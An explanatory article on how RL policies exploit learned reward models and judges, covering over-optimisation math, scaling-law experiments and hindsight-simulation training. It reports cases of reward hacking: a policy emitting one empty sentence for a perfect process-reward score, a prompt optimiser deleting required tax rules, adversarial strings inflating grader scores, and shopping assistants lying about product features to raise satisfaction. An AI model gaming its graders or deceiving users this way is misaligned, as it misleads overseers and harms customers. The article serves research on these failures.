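# How a policy comes to fool a learned grader: over-optimisation, simulated outcomes and co-adaptation

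## Policies, graders and world models: the parts of the training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a board game, the rules determine the score. But no one has a formula for scoring much of what people want from a language model, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary, so developers build a second model to supply the scores. This method became widely known through ChatGPT as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so called because the second model learned to score from people's judgements.

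A learned source of scores makes mistakes, and some of them give answers higher scores than they deserve. Training favours whatever scores well, including these answers. The harm depends on the kind of mistakes, how strongly training optimises for the scores, and whether anyone corrects the scores during training.

### One round of training

The model being trained is called the *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is a prompt x and the action is a complete answer y, so π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. The usual set-up for language models is simpler than that of textbook reinforcement learning, because the answer does not determine the next prompt and one score covers the whole answer. Developers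 also make the reward themselves, whereas in the textbook set-up it is a fixed part of the environment.

A *grader* is any learned system whose score serves as the reward. One round of training then runs as follows. The policy receives a prompt and samples an answer, the grader returns a number, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights θ according to

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y|x).

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the answer y more likely. The factor Ψ measures how good the answer was, commonly as its score minus the average score. The update makes the answer more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative.

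A toy policy has one weight θ and two possible answers, A and B. It gives A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and B otherwise, so at θ = 0 each has probability 0.5. The grader gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, so the average score is 0.5. If the policy samples A, Ψ is 0.5, the gradient is 0.5, and their product is 0.25. If it samples B, both factors change sign and the product is still 0.25. Either way, a step size of 1 raises the probability of A from 50% to about 56%, and enough rounds bring it close to 100%.

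This calculation does not depend on whether A is the better answer. Training uses only the grader's score, which is called the *proxy reward*. The quality that people actually want is called the *true reward*.

### Reward models and judges

The most common grader in RLHF is a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. People find it hard to score an answer but fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer, so developers fit the reward model to comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The human rater preferred the second answer.

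The *Bradley–Terry model* turns scores into a probability of such a preference. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

Suppose an unfinished reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers Ramaphosa is σ(1), about 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. Here the rater chose Ramaphosa, so the loss is 0.31; it would have been 1.31 had the rater chosen Zuma. Lowering this loss over many thousands of pairs raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The network is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. For InstructGPT, the model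 whose recipe ChatGPT followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage and 31,000 in the subsequent reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction, and the data cannot fix an absolute scale. The formula also assumes that all raters share one underlying preference. Liu and colleagues point out that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the fitted reward. Some of a reward model's error is therefore present before policy training starts.

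Developers can also prompt an existing language model to act as a *judge* instead of fitting a grader. An early and widely copied prompt contains a question, two answers, and instructions to compare them impartially, ignore their order and length, and give a verdict of A, B or tie. Judges are attractive when output quality cannot be checked directly, which is the setting *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies. That paper uses a separate "gold-standard" judge, which takes no part in training, to stand in for the true reward.

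*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common way to turn a judge's verdicts into a reward using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the prompt. The judge returns true or false on each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria judged true divided by the sum of the positive weights. Say a rubric gives 3 points for a correct fact and 2 for a stated source, and takes off 1 for padding. An answer with the right fact, no source and some padding gets (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. Each verdict is sampled from the judge's output distribution, so a second call on the same answer can give a different reward. Lambert notes that practitioners often set the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in generation) to zero to reduce this variation.

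### KL divergence: how far the policy has moved

Since the grader is imperfect, developers rarely let the policy chase its score without limit. The usual restraint is on how far the policy may move from its starting point, which they measure by *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a trained policy π and a starting, or reference, policy π_ref, it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

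summed over all possible answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. If the reference policy gives them 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If the reference instead gave A only 1% and training raises it to 50%, the divergence is about 1.61 nats, because the measure puts heavy weight on answers that the reference policy would almost never have produced. Real policies have far too many possible answers to sum over, so developers sample answers from the trained policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

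The restraint enters as a penalty: training maximises the expected score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(y)/β), with r̂(y) the grader's score. For the 50/50 reference and a score gap of 1 in favour of A, it comes out like this:

| Penalty strength β | Final probability of A | KL divergence (nats) |
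|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.69 |

The table is the same whether the grader is right or wrong about A. A KL penalty limits the benefit of a good score exactly as much as it limits the damage from a bad one. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of restraint as of 2026. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm behind the early large RLHF systems, also restricts the size of each update, but this restriction doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total.

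### World models, and the two parts of a grader of consequences

A reward model or judge of the kind above scores the answer itself. But often the answer's consequences are what matter, such as whether the code runs on the customer's server or whether the buyer of the recommended television is happy with it a month later. To score an answer on its consequences, a grader needs a prediction of them.

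A *world model* is a learned predictor of what happens after an action. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, from the agent, which picks the action. In language-based systems, the state and the action can both be text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that takes the interaction so far and the agent's latest action, such as a click or a web search, and generates what the environment would return. Such a model predicts what will happen but doesn't rate how good it is, so someone has to add a scoring rule to get a reward.

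So a grader of consequences has two parts. Write T(y) for the outcome that really follows from answer y, and u for the true value of an outcome. Write T̂ for the grader's prediction of the outcome and û for its valuation. Then

true reward: r(y) = u(T(y))

proxy reward: r̂(y) = û(T̂(y)).

When outcomes are partly random, both expressions become averages over the possible outcomes. An error in T̂ or û can make the proxy wrong, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

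In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants with simulated customers. They defined the customer's utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that fails the customer's requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Suppose the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If the assistant falsely says that Option A has 8K, the customer buys it. If the assistant truthfully says that none does, the customer buys nothing.

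| Grader | Score for "Option A has 8K" | Score for "none has 8K" |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, u(T(y)) | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong prediction, right valuation, u(T̂(y)) | +1 | 0 |
| Right prediction, wrong valuation, û(T(y)) | +1 | 0 |

In the second row, the grader wrongly predicts that the customer will own a suitable television at the best price, but scores that outcome correctly. In the third, the grader correctly predicts that the customer will end up with an unsuitable set, but its scoring rule counts any sale as a success. Both graders give the lie the same reward, but fixing the one in the second row requires data on what customers actually received, while fixing the one in the third requires a better definition of a good result.

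The prediction can come from a person instead of an explicit world model. Someone who rates an assistant on the spot is guessing how things will turn out, and Liang and colleagues model that guess as an expectation under the rater's beliefs, with the rater's preferences held constant. Those beliefs can be wrong, and what the assistant says can shape them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) covers a related case, in which the rater is mistaken about what the AI did. A reward model fitted to either kind of label inherits a faulty T̂ even if the system contains no world model.

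The same division exists in the theory of reinforcement learning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses "environment" for a decision problem without its reward function, and "task" for one without its transition rule, which determines how states follow from actions. An error that reverses the ranking of two policies is reward hacking if it is in the reward function and *model exploitation* if it is in the transition rule.

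*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how much each part contributes in a working system. The test used 274 household tasks in a text game. At every step the policy proposed four actions. A world model predicted what the game would display after each one, and a separate network, the critic, estimated the chance of eventual success from each predicted state. Choosing the action by majority vote among the four proposals solved 56.9% of the tasks. Choosing it by the critic's valuation of the predicted next states solved 66.4%, and giving the critic the true next states instead raised this to 70.4%.

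Much of the four-point gap in success seems to come from the list of available actions that goes with each state, which the world model did not update. When the researchers gave the critic the true observation with the old list, success was 65.3%. Accuracy was also very uneven. The world model's predictions were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. The critic ranked the better of two actions first in 57% of the pairs whose estimated chances of success differed, though it did far better when the values it gave the two actions were far apart.

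The critic also predicts, since it estimates how the rest of the task will go. The split between prediction and valuation therefore depends on how many steps ahead the world model runs. A longer simulation leaves less for û to estimate but gives T̂ more chances to make errors.

### Where the grader's labels come from

In the simplest set-up, developers train the grader once, on answers from an early policy, and keep it fixed for the whole run. The basic two-stage form of RLHF works this way. As the policy changes, the grader increasingly scores answers unlike those it was trained on.

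Alternatively, developers can retrain the grader during the run with *outside labels*, meaning judgements or measurements that neither the policy nor the grader produced. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, lists several sources that can qualify, including human raters and tools such as compilers.

The remaining set-up also retrains the grader, but on labels produced within the training loop. Wu describes self-rewarding methods, in which a language model critiques its own outputs. If those critiques train the next version of the grader, the policy and the grader learn from each other. Labels based on simulated outcomes also come from within the loop if the grader's own world model produced those outcomes, however realistic they look.

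A grader can be trained on fresh answers from the policy without getting its labels from an outside source. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, credits a system named WebRL with reducing reward hacking by training its reward model on the current policy's own attempts. This keeps the grader's training data close to what the policy now does, but it doesn't determine who or what decides whether each attempt succeeded.

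Real systems can combine the two sources. Gao and colleagues trained a critic mainly on real task outcomes, and also on an average of its own valuations of predicted states. They weighted the second signal by how often comparisons with a similar margin had matched real outcomes earlier in training.

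## Over-optimisation: when the score rises and quality falls

Early in training, a higher score usually means a better policy, because any decent grader scores good answers above bad ones most of the time. Later on, a higher score can mean a worse policy. *Over-optimisation* is further optimisation that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a test for it. Write Ĵ(π) for a policy's average proxy reward and J(π) for its average true reward. Over-optimisation occurs between training steps t and t + 1 if

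Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) and J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ).

In practice J has to come from a trusted stand-in, such as expert review or tests that play no part in training.

The test compares the directions of the two changes and ignores the gap between the two scores, because a gap can be harmless. Suppose a grader adds the same constant c to every answer's true reward r, so that r̂ = r + c. With c = 10, three answers worth 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 get 10.2, 10.6 and 10.9. The scores are far too high, but their ranking and differences are correct. Training subtracts the average score before each update, so c drops out and the policy learns what it would have learned from the true reward. The grader is miscalibrated, but a policy can't exploit it, because exploitation requires errors that favour some answers over others.

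A policy can also raise its score while true quality stays flat. This does not meet Wahi's test, but it is still *reward hacking*, the broader term for scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. Some of the recent cases below are of this kind.

### Best-of-n: a small example

Optimising against a grader doesn't require any training. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. Wahi sets up a case with five possible answers:

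| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The grader is nearly right about the three common answers and badly overrates the two rare ones. Someone who checked it on typical output would seldom notice, since d and e together make up 4% of what the policy produces. The averages for best-of-n come out as follows:

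| n | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With up to about eight candidates, selection mostly replaces a and b with c, and both averages rise. With 64 candidates, there is a 93% chance that the pool contains a d or an e, which then wins. With 1,000, the winner is almost always e.

The true reward can also fall from the start. In a second version of the example, Wahi puts the largest error on the most common answer, so the worthless answer a gets the top score of 0.90. The true reward then drops to 0.18 with two candidates and almost zero with eight. The shape of the curve depends on where the errors lie relative to the answers the policy already gives.

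Best-of-n can only move a policy so far. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

a bound that Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues (2025). To see where it comes from, rank all answers by score and take one at percentile u, where 0 is the bottom and 1 the top. It wins only if the other n − 1 candidates fall below it, which makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average logarithm of that factor over the winners is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n if no candidates tie, and ties only lower the divergence. For n = 1,000 the bound is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. In the five-answer example the actual divergence is about 5.2 nats, because the same answers keep recurring among the candidates. The bound grows so slowly that reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion candidates.

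### Goodhart's law and the measured curve

The example illustrates *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975; the modern wording dates from the 1990s. Answer length is a typical case for language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, so a reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. A policy trained on those scores can make its answers longer without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail: optimisation selects for noise in it, its link with quality breaks down at extreme values, the link was never causal, or someone deliberately manipulates it.

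In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect that this adage describes. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They defined this "gold" model's score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

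The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

and under best-of-n it fitted R(d) = d(α − βd). The constants α and β come from the data (this β has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty). Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first and β how strongly it turns down later.

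The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, and the gain there is 1.8. At about 148 nats the gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. Only after that did they run n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the origin, where it implies an infinite slope.

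Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their scores held up better under optimisation. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with a KL penalty as without one, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe divergence limit for one method may be wrong for the other.

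These results all measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one. If human raters choose answers that merely look good, that adds a source of over-optimisation that the gold-model design can't detect.

### How much gain the data can support

More comparisons gave better results in the 2022 experiments, but the researchers found no clean rule linking α and β to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the answers to different prompts overlap. The training data consist of M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt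 to come. The starting policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns the average. For any policy that uses the data and stays within a KL budget of K nats, the expected gain over the starting policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof establishes two separate limits, and the smaller one applies.

The limit σ√(2K) comes from restricting the new policy's KL divergence from the old one to K nats. Under a normal distribution, an answer z standard deviations above average has a probability of roughly e^(−z²/2). Concentrating a policy on answers that rare requires a divergence of about z²/2 nats, so K nats allow a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. The proof makes this exact with a standard inequality. The average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Let f be s times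 the amount by which the reward exceeds its mean. The inequality then limits the gain to at most K/s + sσ²/2 for every positive s. This bound is smallest at s = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other limit, σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM suit a new prompt. The data carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. At best, the policy picks the top answer among about 2pM candidates, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an answer whose expected reward is average.

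Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and p is 0.001, a value chosen only for illustration. Then 2pM is 600, log 601 is 6.4, and the data limit is √12.8 · σ, or about 3.6σ. The KL limit equals the data limit at 6.4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,600 candidates. Further divergence can't raise the bound. Ten times as much data would raise the data limit only to about 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons and a well-built proxy achieve gains of the same order, even when the labels are noisy. To test the dependence on M with real models, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

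A straight line in √(log M) explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in those peaks with noiseless labels, and 94.7% to 96.3% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, and the two can't be distinguished for that proxy. The tests favoured √(log M) for both larger proxies with noiseless labels. The evidence is therefore good that returns to extra data diminish very quickly, but weaker for the exact formula. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers, and did not train any policy with reinforcement learning.

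The bound explains why gains stop but doesn't by itself explain why they reverse, because they could level off and stay there. The proof that large gains are achievable uses a proxy that gives each answer the best estimate the data allow, so an unfamiliar answer gets an average score. With that proxy, the expected true reward always equals the expected proxy reward, so over-optimisation can't happen.

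Real reward models extrapolate and give some unfamiliar answers very high scores. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a policy that optimises hard enough to reach those answers would fall back to the average reward, or below it if the overrated answers are worse than average. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the decline in their 2022 experiments mainly to reward models failing on answers unlike their training data.

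### When unfamiliar outcomes are much worse than average

The harm over-optimisation can do depends on what lies outside the data. In the model above, the policy loses little more than its gains. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a setting where quality falls much further. The agent knows its environment and picks whatever policy maximises a fixed proxy reward. The reward is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

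Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of competently maximising a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with such a goal would rearrange the world into whatever scored well, and people would almost certainly hate the result. Marklund and colleagues consider settings where the second baseline is far below the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between them.

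Their main claim is that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist reward will end up below the threshold unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. They measure this information as the mutual information, in bits, between the true reward and the proxy. Any fixed-length message from which the agent could build the proxy, such as a set of human comparisons, must be at least that many bits long. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

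One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it acts at random, it is unlikely to do much damage, since even getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill, so the danger in this model comes from competent agents.

In both theories, limited information about the true reward can support only a limited amount of optimisation, but the theories differ greatly on how bad the result is when optimisation exceeds that limit. The milder model seems closer for chat answers, because the answers whose true reward is uncertain are mostly just mediocre or strange text. The harsher one fits an agent with wide powers over something that already works well, where most possible changes are for the worse. It also assumes that the agent fully maximises its proxy, which current training with limited divergence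 doesn't produce.

### Recent cases with fixed graders

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The only reward came from *process reward models*, graders that score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The researchers tracked the share of correct answers separately.

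| Grader | What it estimates | Reward during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (1.5 billion parameters) | Chance that the solution will succeed | From about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Never above 3–4% |
| Qwen (7 billion parameters) | Whether any step is wrong | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

In the Qwen run, the policy ended up answering every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step. This run is over-optimisation by Wahi's test, although accuracy had little room to fall because the model could solve almost none of the problems at the start. In the Skywork run, accuracy stagnated, so that run is reward hacking without a clear decline.

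To find out what the Skywork run had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, given how few answers were correct.

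Earlier tests of the graders were misleading. Rewording ordinary solutions changed their scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, although that test used a larger Skywork model than the training run did. The researchers also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string for the small Skywork grader raised the average score on eight unseen solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The same attack failed against the Qwen grader, whose average score fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Yet within 100 steps of ordinary training, the policy learned to get a perfect score from the Qwen grader with an empty answer, so resistance to one kind of search is weak evidence of resistance to another.

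A policy can also exploit a grader without a change to its weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt to raise that model's score. In a contract-review task, a judge checked whether the reviewing model's explanation of a defect matched a human reviewer's. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain key terms, and the rewritten prompt made the model open every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding defects did not change.

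In another run quality did fall. A data error had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses, so the model lost points for correctly reporting that they were missing. The optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the prompt. Wahi is a single author reporting single runs on small test sets, so the cases show that this can happen in production but not how often.

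### Will any search for high grades find the grader's errors?

In these cases trial and error found the flaws. Alex Turner's essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* is about agents that consider many possible plans, get a grade for each, and carry out the one with the highest grade.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so developers can check the grader on only a tiny fraction of them. The rest probably include bad plans with extremely high grades. If the grader is a simulated human, for instance, a plan might contain text that manipulates the simulation into approving it. A weak search will probably miss such plans, but a strong one will find them because it looks for very high grades. To be safe, the grader would have to rank good plans above every bad plan the search can reach. Turner thinks developers who attempt this are setting themselves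 a ridiculously hard problem.

Even if developers train a cheaper reward model on a flawless but expensive reward signal, the model can still be wrong about situations far from its training data. New labels can correct an error after the policy has exploited it, but an agent that understands the world well can devise a high-scoring plan it has never tried, and the first attempt may already do serious damage.

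One objection is that planning is too useful to give up, and that any agent that plans must compare its options by some internal standard, which amounts to a grader. In the discussion of his essay, Turner answers that he accepts planning but objects to building an agent that pursues high grades from, say, a grader that values diamonds, instead of an agent that values diamonds itself. If a plan gets a high estimate by mistake and yields no diamonds, the agent that pursues high grades has still succeeded by its own standard, while the agent that values diamonds has failed by its own and so has a reason to double-check suspicious estimates.

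Critics reply that this only moves the problem. Developers still have to get the right goal into the agent, probably by training it on a grader's scores, and errors in those scores can end up in the goal the agent uses to check its plans. On this view, the size of the error matters more than whether it is in a separate grader or inside the agent.

One can also accept that the argument holds for unlimited search but deny that useful systems need unlimited search. Developers can limit how far a policy moves, or penalise outcomes unlike anything the grader has seen. The grader then has to be reliable only within a smaller region. However, these restrictions may rule out the best available plan because it is unfamiliar, and the detector of unfamiliar outcomes also has to stay reliable under the policy's search.

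Much therefore depends on whether graders become robust faster than policies become good at exploiting them. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, trivial cases aside, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. A grader that falls short of that could still be good enough in practice. Larger graders seem harder to exploit. In the 2022 experiments, β shrank as reward models grew, and the 100-token attack that tripled the small Skywork grader's scores raised those of its 7-billion-parameter version only from 0.320 to 0.377. Better instructions may not help much. Wahi rewrote a judge's scoring rubric four times without improving its agreement with reference scores. Agreement improved only when Wahi made the judge give its reasons before its score.

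Gao and colleagues compared starting policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This counts against the idea that a larger policy automatically exploits its grader more. But they compared only two sizes, and they thought models of the time were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when it is trained to maximise that model's output than when the output has little to do with its training goal, as with a tool that only inspects the system's internals. The same model may therefore be more trustworthy as a monitor than as a source of reward.

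## Rewarding simulated outcomes: what it protects against and what it does not

Most of the graders above score the answer itself, so an answer that only sounds good can score as well as one that leads to a good result. One remedy is to wait for the answer's consequences and score those. Real consequences are often slow to appear or harmful, so developers can have a world model predict them instead. A reward computed from these predictions is a *simulated-outcome reward*.

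The argument for rewarding simulated outcomes is that on-the-spot ratings depend on a guess about the future, which the assistant's words can distort. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user wants code that fits a curve to some data, and gets one program whose curve passes through every point and another whose curve misses a few. A rater will probably prefer the perfect fit, even though that curve may follow random variation in the data and fail on new points. Nobody has tried to deceive the rater in this example, but training on such ratings rewards whatever makes people expect a good result, including false claims, which are very effective at it.

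### Foresight value and hindsight value

Write s for the facts about the world, such as the features of each television in a shop, and z for the customer's state of mind at the end of the conversation. Let EU(s, z) be the utility to expect if the facts are s and the customer acts on z. Liang and colleagues then define two averages of this quantity:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs b(s|z)

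hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs P(s).

The customer's state of mind affects both values because it determines what the customer does. In the foresight value, it also determines how well the customer expects that action to turn out.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television. A suitable set is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. The assistant falsely claims that Option A has 8K, and the customer, now 90% sure of it, buys A. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A world model that puts the chance of 8K at 5% gives a hindsight value of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. If the assistant had told the truth, the customer would have bought nothing and both values would be 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth under foresight but lower under hindsight. A more convincing lie that makes the customer 99% sure raises the foresight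 value to 0.98 and leaves the hindsight value at −0.9.

Some consequences take a long time to appear, so it matters how far ahead the evaluator can see. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees N steps ahead, the estimated difference in value between two policies is off by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount applied for each further step, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 6.3 for ten steps and 0.09 for fifty. This error comes only from cutting the future short. The set-up treats the human and the AI as sharing one world model and differing only in their beliefs about the current facts, so the proof doesn't cover a simulator that is wrong about what an action leads to.

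### How the training works

Liang and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). In the shopping version it goes as follows.

1. A script invents the products. It draws a product type, a price band and, for each of eight features, a description that is positive, negative or unspecified. This allows 3⁸ = 6,561 different profiles per product type.
2. The assistant receives the features of three options. A language model plays a customer with one absolute requirement, who can't see the features and in some scenarios can't see the prices either.
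3. After the conversation, the simulated customer reasons in writing and then picks one of four actions: buy A, buy B, buy C or buy nothing.
4. A world model simulates the outcome, for instance that the television turns out not to have 8K.
5. The customer does this at two shops and says which gave the better service, taking into account both the conversations and the outcomes.
6. The researchers train the assistant on 10,000 such comparisons and keep another 1,000 for validation. They either fit a reward model and run PPO, or use DPO (direct preference optimisation), which adjusts the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

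The baseline is RLHF with immediate feedback, which leaves out step 4. Its feedback also comes from the simulated customer, so the comparison isolates the effect of showing the outcome.

Most of the experiments used *partial hindsight*, in which the customer learns only about the item bought. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer learns all the facts. The assistants were Meta's language models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters played the customer. In two other settings with the same scheme, the assistant recommends restaurants, with features such as pasta freshness and service quality, or online courses, with features such as the instructor's background and whether the course gives a certificate.

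### What happened to satisfaction and utility

The researchers measured true utility from the product data by the formula given earlier, which runs from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. If price doesn't matter to the customer, any suitable item earns 1. They also rescaled satisfaction ratings from the usual five points to a range of −1 to 1. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, the averages were:

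| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight, 70B simulator | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, 70B simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied but much worse off than if they had bought nothing. As PPO training went on, satisfaction rose while utility fell, which is over-optimisation as defined earlier. Hindsight feedback made the average utility positive, but satisfaction was 0.41 (3.8 out of 5) instead of 0.97 (4.9 out of 5). Some customers now heard that no suitable product existed.

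Liang and colleagues report that RLHS also did better than RLHF in the restaurant and course settings. Training on the shopping task affected results on unrelated tests too. On HaluEval, which asks a model to spot made-up content, Llama-3-8B got 57% of the question-answering items right before training, 50% after RLHF and 58% after RLHS. For summaries, the figures were 58%, 51% and 60%. On these tests, RLHS avoided the drop in accuracy that followed RLHF, but improved only slightly on the original model.

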